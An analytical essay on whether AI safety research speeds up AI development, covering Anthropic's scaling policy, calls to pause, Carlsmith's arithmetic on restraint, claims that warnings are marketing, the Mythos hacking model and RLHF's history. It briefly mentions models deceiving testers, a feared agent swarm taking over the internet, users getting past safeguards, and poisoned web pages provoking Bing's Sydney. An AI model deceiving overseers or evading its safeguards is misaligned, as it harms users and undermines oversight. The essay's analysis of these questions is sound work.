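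When a company weakens a safety practice, the response of other companies is another test of whether they copy it or respond to regulation. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, and a critic wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had stopped promising to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else had released one first. The critic asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. GovAI feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do so while the law stays the same or gets stricter, that will be strong evidence that they copy Anthropic, even when this means weakening their commitments. If they keep their commitments, regulation is more likely to be the cause of their safety practices.

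Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. The success of the commitments therefore depends partly on other developers copying them.

Dubach's test compares how fast safety practices and capabilities spread between companies. He thought the evidence up to May 2026 leaned towards capabilities spreading faster, though he gave no measurements. The comparison is useful for judging whether safety is keeping up, but it can't show why a practice spread. It would also need to give more weight to practices that require companies to give up more. A rival can write a safety framework in a few months without losing a customer. It would mean much more if rivals started holding back finished models for four months, as Anthropic did with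 Mythos.

### Was 2023 too early to slow down?

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down then "made little sense", because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world, and they weren't capable of serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants the industry to slow down. He says today's models offer an almost endless supply of lessons, and that an extra year or two to learn from them could greatly reduce the risk.

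The objection is that someone could have made this argument before every new model. The next model will always resemble the systems people fear more closely than the current one does, so it will be more informative to study. A company that sells models will therefore always have a safety reason to build another.

Amodei can reply that he named the abilities that matter and changed his mind once models had them. That makes his argument less open-ended, but it would be more convincing if he or anyone else at the company had said in 2023 that these abilities would be the signal to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be making this judgement, since Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

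Waiting for informative models is also risky. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his essay, a swarm like OpenAI's could be able to take over the entire internet. By his own account, very little time separates models strong enough to learn from and models strong enough to cause a catastrophe. That gap is so short partly because of the investment and automated research that built up after 2023.

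His comparison with bacteria is also too strong. The first RLHF experiments used a simulated robot far weaker than anything available in 2023, and companies still built on the result. His point about agents is more convincing, because researchers couldn't have studied how swarms of them misbehave before such swarms existed. But the time had uses other than alignment research. He writes that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and governments could have used some in 2023 to work out how to inspect AI companies or enforce a later pause.

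### Time, and something to do with it

Carlsmith argues that people shouldn't have to choose between slowing AI down and learning to make it safe. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he distinguishes three abilities: developing more capable AI safely (safety progress), judging how much risk a given step involves, and holding development back when safety requires it (capability restraint). In a 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, says that restraint gives people more time and that they should use it mainly for safety research.

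A simplified version of Carlsmith's arithmetic shows why safety research and restraint make each other more valuable. Suppose each year of delay lets researchers lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by r percentage points. That year also carries b points of risk from dangers that a safe superintelligence would have removed, such as engineered pandemics. Delay is worthwhile if r is larger than b. Carlsmith puts b at about 0.1 if the concern is the survival of civilisation, and at about 0.75 if it is the yearly risk of death for people now alive. He thinks research could easily keep r above either figure for at least a few years. Delay would achieve little if nobody did safety research, because r would be close to zero, and researchers might not get those years without restraint.

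Nobody has measured r, and people who think current alignment research is hopeless would set it near zero. Still, the reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants a temporary pause and also wants safety research to stop, because someone has to work out when it is safe to end the pause. Carlsmith adds that technical work can help make the case for restraint. Researchers who show officials a model behaving dangerously give them a reason to act.

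Carlsmith also questions how firmly defenders should rely on the claim that someone else will build the technology anyway. In his example, two countries could race to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if the first country builds it while the second holds back, 60 percent if the second gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too, but one that expects restraint would add 40 points of risk by rushing. Expecting a race can therefore help cause one. He admits that this argument fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger and would rush regardless.

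Carlsmith's disagreement with MIRI comes down partly to how long a pause could last. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent, and leave alignment to them. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, and doubts that a worldwide pause would hold for so long. Governments can monitor large data centres much more easily than they can stop people finding more efficient algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would be working on them and with less computing power, but he still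 wouldn't count on the pause lasting decades.

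## The case that safety warnings serve as promotion

People at both MIRI, which wants AI development to stop, and Anthropic, which wants to stay near the front of it, think AI could cause a catastrophe. Other critics care less about whether such warnings are true than about who gains from them. If warnings help AI companies win customers, investors or laws that suit them, safety research could speed up AI even when it finds only dangers.

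In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes three versions of the charge that safety warnings serve as promotion, and rejects all three. Warnings may advertise the product, since an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to help run a business. They may draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Or they may persuade governments to trust only a few large companies with AI and ban everyone else. People often treat these claims as one, but they need different evidence, and all three could be true without anyone lying.

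### Who gains from a warning

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and repeats them as dangers. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta has built a mind-control ray is repeating that sales pitch, even if the technology doesn't control anyone's mind.

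Vinsel was complaining about critics, who can promote a technology without any company asking them to. Safety research could do the same, because showing that a model can deceive its testers also shows that the model is clever. One could test whether this promotion works by comparing how customers and investors respond to an alarming result with how they respond to equally prominent news of ordinary progress.

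The complaint about distraction often comes from critics of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has come to treat AI as a threat to humanity's survival. These critics think speculation about the future takes attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

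But AI companies have also publicised harm that had already happened. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026, two days before Amodei's essay on pacing. Anthropic said that people had repeatedly got past its safeguards to attempt cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns and mass surveillance, and had often succeeded. A company trying to keep present harms out of the news would be unlikely to publish that. Warnings about extinction could still draw attention away from complaints about plagiarism or water use, and counting news stories and bills before and after a major warning would help to show whether they do.

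Critics who expect warnings to bring favourable rules disagree about the motive. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, thinks the big American companies are really afraid of competition. He says they would like to stop competing with one another and be protected from Chinese rivals, and a story about dangerous AI might help them achieve both.

Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but complains that Amodei's proposals for pacing AI all benefit Anthropic. One example is Amodei's wish to make every company adopt the kinds of tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Karpf expects Amodei to revise his proposals if they ever get in the company's way, and adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

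It is hard to tell from this example whether Amodei is seeking an advantage, because the race to the top also predicts that a careful company will ask for laws requiring what it already does. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports rules that burden it more than its rivals.

Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in September 2026, also treats the fear as sincere. He writes that many AI researchers and the people who want to stop them share an "almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon replace humanity. In his view, this belief leads would-be regulators, including industry leaders, to push AI into the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. He argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public less informed about AI and without the technology to defend itself against harmful uses.

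Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, raised almost the opposite worry. He called Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. About ten weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its newest model, so that part of his complaint is out of date. Petti and Legum could both be right about different proposals, but the same rule is unlikely to be toothless and also create a monopoly.

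### Whether the fear is real

Alexander answers that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried as the companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Of all those surveyed, 72 percent wanted the field to prioritize safety research more.

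The numbers depend on who is asked and how. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues gave each participant one of three questions about extinction. One was about AI advances in general, another about people being unable to control AI, and the third about the next 100 years. The median answer to the general question was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, whose mean answer to a similar question before the event was 50.5 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

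Scientific American criticised how the survey framed its questions. Grace, who has led all four rounds, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust her methods were.

Even the lower figures make it hard to believe that companies invented the fear. But they don't show that outsiders are as worried as company staff, because that would require asking staff the same question. Some insiders may be more worried. Petti notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees a 10 percent chance of extinction within the next decade alone.

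Some of the people Alexander names risked or gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He counts Hinton as independent of the big companies, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he quit to warn people about AI. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, even though he would have a commercial reason to issue warnings if they were good advertising.

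Alexander also points out that Amodei was worried about AI long before he had a company. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei debated superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, in an exchange whose record runs to 62 pages. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told an interviewer that he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that AI companies might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how they would raise more money and win.

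This history makes it very unlikely that Amodei came up with the idea of cooperation in 2026 to help sell shares. But Brockman's reaction shows that a company's leaders can want different things, and that one executive's honest fear may be useful to another who doesn't share it.

Alexander also argues that a plot to frighten the public would be "incredibly dumb" as a business plan. Events in September 2026 partly support him, since many lawmakers responded to the warnings by calling for regulation and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Whether this is bad for business depends on what lawmakers do next. If Doctorow is right about what the companies want, they might happily accept some regulation in return for protection from competitors.

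Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false", which goes further than his evidence. He gives good reasons to think that Amodei and many others who warn about AI aren't pretending to be afraid. But Karpf and Petti had already granted that the fear is real, and criti-hype doesn't depend on dishonesty. A drug company may sincerely warn that its new painkiller is dangerously strong, and some customers will want it for that reason.

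### The model Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous to release to everyone, which gave outsiders a chance to compare a warning with what the model could do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

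Anthropic gave the model to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million produced. Anthropic also wrote that the new abilities gave the United States and its allies one more reason to keep well ahead in AI. Using evidence of danger as a reason to stay ahead in building the technology is very close to what critics of safety research fear.

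The security researcher Bruce Schneier soon called the announcement a "PR play" that had worked. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims without questioning them. Yet he thought the danger was real and that those panicking were right about it, even if nobody could predict its timing. He was more dismissive in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026), where he said many smaller models were just as capable.

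Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell a shelter for $100 million, but only to customers they choose. He conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate. He also thought fear was probably the most effective way to argue that only a few trustworthy people should control AI, so he was accusing Anthropic of seeking power as well as sales.

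The joke is a little unfair, since Anthropic was giving away the $100 million as credit. Altman also runs a competing company. According to Schneier, OpenAI had responded to Anthropic's good press by announcing that its own model was just as scary and that it wouldn't release that model to the public either.

Other observers disagreed about how seriously to take the announcement. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a security expert who thought it "smells overhyped", partly because people couldn't evaluate the model themselves. The independent developer Simon Willison found the risks credible and thought it was reasonable to give trusted teams extra time. Some people found a video about Mythos presented by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours too alarmist, and in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he put the chance that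 they were right at 50/50.

A few outsiders could test the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the version that Anthropic gave to partners later managed 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say how the model would do against a well-defended one.

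That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities, both of which an attacker needs. The group combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two models because they used an early version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

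The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer program. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered than in finding flaws.

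Anthropic had claimed a leap in Mythos's ability both to find flaws and to exploit them, but the evidence supports only the claim about exploiting them. Schneier therefore had reason to question the claim about finding flaws, but he was wrong that smaller models were just as capable if he meant carrying out attacks. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that the belief that Mythos was better at finding flaws was "just not true", and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. One of his readers pointed out that, without those details, he couldn't be sure of his own claim either.

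Epoch AI concluded that the model's hacking abilities weren't just hype. The announcement was still excellent publicity, and a largely true warning may be better publicity than a false one. The warning was poorly suited to distracting people from present harms, because criminals already attack computer systems. Showing that it accelerated AI would require evidence that the attention brought Anthropic more money than the company lost by keeping the model off general sale until June.

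Some critics of AI think their own side relies too much on accusations of hype. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer argue that such accusations, including the dismissal of doom talk as advertising, are dangerously inadequate when AI tools are costing people their visas and a jobs crisis is unfolding. Similarly, anyone who dismissed Mythos as merely marketing would have missed a real increase in the ability to attack software.

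### The campaign against the people giving warnings

Some of the people who call safety warnings self-serving also have something to gain. Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in a Twitter thread that was viewed 173 million times, and a wave of attacks on safety advocates followed. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts spreading the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine types. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked METR or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine types existed before the resignation but spiked after it.

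Johnston traced much of this activity to accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for it. They included Leading the Future, an industry-backed advocacy group, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of the political campaigning. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Johnston's evidence doesn't establish how much of the campaign was coordinated. He chose the accounts because they were spreading these attacks, and a resignation that drew so much attention would have led many people to respond on their own. He also found critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss the warnings as industry hype. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk, and says any powerful interest group deserves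 scepticism.

The campaign counts against the idea that frightening people about AI helps the whole industry, since part of the industry is paying to reassure them. It fits better with the claim that warnings lead to rules that favour the largest companies. An investor in many young AI companies has good reason to oppose such rules and to say that the people asking for them are only protecting themselves.

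## The case that the effect depends on the research and its setting

Safety research includes many kinds of work, though critics and defenders often discuss it as if it were one activity. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Andrew Critch and David Krueger, 2020) covers 29 kinds of AI research that bear on the risk of human extinction, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is largely a list of about 800 links. All this work is unlikely to have the same effect on how soon powerful AI arrives or how dangerous it is, so some researchers judge each project separately by asking who will use the results and for what.

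### Who uses the result

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself. An AI that obeys its user's intentions will also help a user who wants to build an unsafe AGI, for instance by writing code. Interpretability tools help developers understand what they are building, which lets them build it faster. A truthful AI will give truthful answers to someone who asks how to build something unsafe.

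Critch thinks that advances in alignment almost always bring AGI closer, because companies immediately use them to ship products and improve their own tools. But he doesn't assume that faster means more dangerous. He was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 so quickly, because it helped the public start dealing with AI. He also thinks an early AGI could be safer if it prevents an overhang of computing power. He advises researchers to develop what he calls a social model of how people, businesses and governments will use their ideas, instead of looking for a field that is certain to help humanity.

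A commenter on *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, who works on technical alignment, wrote that practically every technical alignment researcher talks about governance and races to the bottom all the time. That may be true, but researchers can talk about governance often and still choose their projects for other reasons.

A reader of *Safety isn't safety without a social model* made the better objection that research on obedience helps on average if the main danger is an AI that pursues a badly specified goal, and an AI that obeys the wrong people is a much smaller one. That would hold even if the research brings AGI forward and the researcher never thinks about who will use it. The objection is fair, though the reader has to assume something about the people giving the orders, which is already a crude social model.

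The danger from those people depends partly on their level of access to the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that anyone who can chat with a model can try to trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Retraining it with RLHF requires at least a service that lets customers adjust the model. Steering it by changing its internal activity usually requires access that only its developer has. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can use all of these methods and can also undo the safety training.

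Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that several influential alignment methods probably make catastrophic misuse more likely, because they make models easier to control, and a model that nobody can control is hard to misuse on purpose. They call this conclusion speculative, and they examined only a few methods. The inventors of constitutional AI, a version of RLHF in which a model supplies the feedback instead of people, admitted that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Robustness research, by contrast, is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone gives it strange or hostile inputs, so it doesn't offer an obvious new way to misuse the model.

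### When only careful companies adopt a method

A safety method can also raise risk without anyone misusing it, if companies are free to ignore it. The argument has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster, so a lead tends to grow.
2. Careful companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones, because meeting higher safety standards takes time and money.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
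4. Without laws or political pressure, careful companies adopt new safety methods and reckless ones mostly don't.

If all four are true, each new safety method slows down the careful companies and makes a reckless one more likely to lead.

Suppose a careful company will build AGI in 24 months, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and a reckless company will build it in 26 months, with a 30 percent chance. Whichever finishes first determines the outcome for everyone. Researchers then invent a method that halves the risk from any AI built with it. Its effect on the overall risk depends on how much it delays development and which companies use it.

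| Situation | Careful company finishes | Reckless company finishes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new method | Month 24 | Month 26 | 10% |
| Method takes 3 months, only the careful company uses it | Month 27 | Month 26 | 30% |
| Method takes 3 months, law makes both use it | Month 27 | Month 29 | 5% |
| Method costs nothing, only the careful company uses it | Month 24 | Month 26 | 5% |
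| Method saves 1 month, both use it | Month 23 | Month 25 | 5% |

When only the careful company adopts the three-month method, the risk triples, even though the method works perfectly. AGI also arrives two months later than it would have without the research, so research can make the world more dangerous while slowing AI down. In practice, the careful company might make up a one-month deficit by luck. But this is unlikely under the premise that leads grow, since the leader attracts more investment and has better models to help with its research.

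If the method takes no extra time or resources, caution no longer slows a company down, and the second premise fails. If the method also improves the product, the fourth premise fails too, because even a reckless company has a selfish reason to adopt it. RLHF was roughly this kind of method. Critics can fairly say that it sped up AI, but it is hard to argue that it also put companies that refused to use it ahead.

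The example also assumes that the first company to build AGI determines the outcome. If both companies eventually build it and each poses a separate risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 37 percent without the method and 33.5 percent when only the careful company uses it. Uneven adoption then still reduces the risk, though by a disappointing amount.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. Anthropic has stayed near the frontier, though Amodei thinks it lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can keep competition from putting cautious developers at a disadvantage. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that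 a careful company might start cutting corners if it lost its lead.

Even if every premise holds, the argument is a poor reason to stop the research. The same three-month method that triples the risk when it is optional halves it when the law requires both companies to use it. Someone persuaded by the argument should therefore put more effort into getting such laws passed.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

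Another way to judge a project is to ask whether it helps protection arrive before the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in 2002. He thought nobody could permanently prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but people could affect how fast different technologies arrived, and perhaps in what order. He argued that they should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

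In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg uses vaccines and long sea voyages as a historical example of technologies that could have arrived in a better order. He sees no strong reason why the voyages had to come first, and earlier vaccines could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. His best current example is encryption. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all of today's codes, so engineers are racing to put stronger codes in place before anyone builds such a computer.

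For AI, *Against racing to AGI* compares a "safety range", the level of capability that researchers know how to handle, with the "capability frontier", the level that developers have reached. The danger begins when the frontier passes the safety range. Suppose an adequate alignment method is ten years away and the AI that needs it is nine years away. If a project brings the method forward by three years and the AI by one, the method arrives in seven years, a year before the AI. If it instead brings the method forward by one year and the AI by two, the AI arrives two years before the method rather than one.

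Researchers have to predict these effects before they do the work, and people have often been bad at this. In the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to make surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret. American engineers translated it and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

Bostrom's own examples now look doubtful. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, notes that in 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. The list also included surveillance. Nielsen suspects that most people today would not call work on superintelligence protective, though he is coming to think they might be wrong. He found that thoughtful people disagree about many other cases. A missile shield looks defensive,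 but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first.

Predicting the effects of alignment research also requires knowing how AI goes wrong. *When is AI safety research harmful* uses the example of a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Nobody will buy it until someone fixes that. If failures become gradually less severe as researchers learn more, the fix also makes later robots somewhat safer. But if a much more capable AI fails suddenly and in a completely different way, the fix may do little except make the early robots profitable enough to fund that AI's development. The post still favours continuing the research under this much uncertainty, because stopping a research programme is easier than starting one.

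Prediction is sometimes possible. Sandberg thinks it is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. He considers alignment a clear case of work that should come before the technology it protects against. But he warns that the effects of general-purpose technologies are unpredictable, and AI is arguably as general-purpose as any technology. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, studied the same approach under another name and concluded only that anticipating effects and changing the timing are both "sometimes viable".

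One forecast about safety research turned out well. Two years before ChatGPT, Critch (2020) scored ten research areas in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* by how much they would help to prevent an AI catastrophe. He gave preference learning, the area that includes RLHF, 1 out of 10. He expected companies to use it to make products that people wanted, which would bring powerful AI into use sooner and leave less time to agree on treaties. He gave interpretability 8, although he expected companies to use that to speed up development too. He called the scores entirely subjective, and one good forecast doesn't show that researchers can make such forecasts reliably.

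Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, proposes a test that needs less foresight. He asks whether a project makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially for governance and defence. By this test, he thinks many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. A commenter replied that Nielsen's preferred defences only delay the danger, whereas an aligned superintelligence could provide a lasting solution. It is also unclear how the test applies to research that does both, such as a study that informs officials and improves a company's reputation.

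### Cost, access, publication and law

On this view, a safety method's effect depends largely on how much it costs to adopt, who can use it, whether its inventors publish it, and whether the law requires it. Cost matters because a company that pays to reduce the risk of extinction shares the benefit with everyone else and so has too little reason to pay, as Krueger (2023) points out in *Sociotechnical AI safety*. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) describes ways to publish partially, such as giving access only to trusted researchers who accept certain terms. Laws can make adoption more even, but *From Principles to Rules* (2024) warns that detailed rules give companies little incentive to find better ways of complying.

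Teaching models to follow instructions is cheap and makes them more useful. Once someone publishes a method, rivals will copy it whether or not the law requires it, and so will people with bad intentions if they can retrain a model. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining a published model to give far more help with making pandemic viruses cost only a few hundred dollars. This kind of research will therefore spread widely and speed up AI, but it will protect people only from models that misunderstand or ignore their users. Companies would also pay for much of it themselves, so a charity that funds it may add little.

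Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon take time, may delay a release and add nothing to the product. Their developers can publish the method and overall results, but have good reason to share the most dangerous questions only with people they trust. A reckless company can skip the tests, so a careful one could lose its lead by running them. A law requiring the tests would place that burden on every company.

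The tests can also make that law more likely. Critch argues that officials rarely require what companies can plausibly call impossible. Researchers remove that excuse when they have a method ready, and Critch calls this legitimizing a demand for governance. Such safety research can make regulating AI seem more acceptable, as well as building it. But if lawmakers act two years after the tests appear, only careful companies will have paid for testing during those two years.

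## How much AI capability has come from safety research

Critch's forecast about preference learning came true when OpenAI built products with RLHF. Most arguments about safety research speeding up AI focus on that method. How much RLHF sped up AI depends on how well OpenAI could have done without it and how soon someone else would have developed it.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, a program practises a task and learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward. Someone has to define the reward, which is easy in a video game that keeps score and hard if the task is scrambling an egg. Researchers had spent years trying to use people's ratings instead, but mostly on much simpler tasks. A program may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying a person to judge all of it was too expensive.

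Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second program to predict the person's judgements. The simulated robot learned its backflip this way. The agent (the program that acts) practises to earn reward from this predictor. Meanwhile, a person compares pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the predictor adjusts its scores to fit all the choices so far. The person can also call two clips equal or skip the pair.

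The predictor scores each moment of a clip. If the scores for two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give 73 percent. The penalty for each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the predicted chance of the choice the person made. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Chess rating systems convert the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning in the same way.

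Christiano and colleagues assumed that people chose at random one time in ten, to allow for mistakes. They also kept collecting people's choices while the agent trained, because otherwise it could settle on behaviour that the predictor wrongly scored highly.

With this method, people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the agent did. Five hours or less of a person's time was enough to train the agent on most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks, and on some of them it did better than an agent trained on the real score. Christiano and his co-authors, who included Dario Amodei, were interested in usefulness as well as safety from the beginning. They thought that a way to communicate complicated goals could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

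By his account, Christiano tried to apply the method to language models almost at once, in mid-2017, but the prototype wasn't promising enough to scale up. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. After a second project, Christiano thought the method looked ready to use in products. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and that work led to the 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues.

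For the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts with sample answers, 33,000 with rankings, and 31,000 for the final round of training. Most of the prompts came from its customers. Raters preferred a small tuned model to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model it had trained with RLHF to hold a conversation, and let anyone use it for free. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. They couldn't recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

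### What RLHF added

OpenAI could also make GPT-3 useful by putting a few worked examples in each prompt, or by training the model to imitate good answers without any rankings. Christiano argued in 2023 that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that RLHF therefore mattered little to the company's income at that stage.

OpenAI's own figures don't quite support him. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the largest RLHF model to plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples 71 percent of the time. The RLHF model also won about 73 percent of comparisons with the baseline OpenAI had trained by imitation. If imitation had been nearly as good, that figure would have been close to 50 percent. But raters only chose the better of two answers, and a small improvement that everybody notices can win most comparisons without being worth much money.

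Christiano relied on a different comparison, between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained 002 by imitation and 003 with RLHF, and he had seen tests suggesting "real but modest" differences between them. That comparison doesn't reliably isolate the effect of RLHF either, because OpenAI may have used different data for the two models.

He thought ChatGPT took off for other reasons. OpenAI had designed it for ordinary people instead of software developers, and made it very easy to try. The public also hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. One of his readers disagreed, having found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better on the day it came out.

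It is also unclear how far RLHF gave models new abilities. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their tuned models could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes in other languages, although the training data contained very little of either. But GPT-3 could already do such tasks if the user wrote the prompt carefully. RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use, which is acceleration by the commercial route more than by technical spillover.

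Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, came out a few months after ChatGPT and offered a possible test of how much RLHF was worth. The person who had estimated ChatGPT's effect at $10 billion relied on a guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and concluded that the next-best method produced something no company could sell. Others thought Microsoft had done a poor job, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF didn't. Sydney could also search the web, so users could provoke it by publishing pages for it to find.

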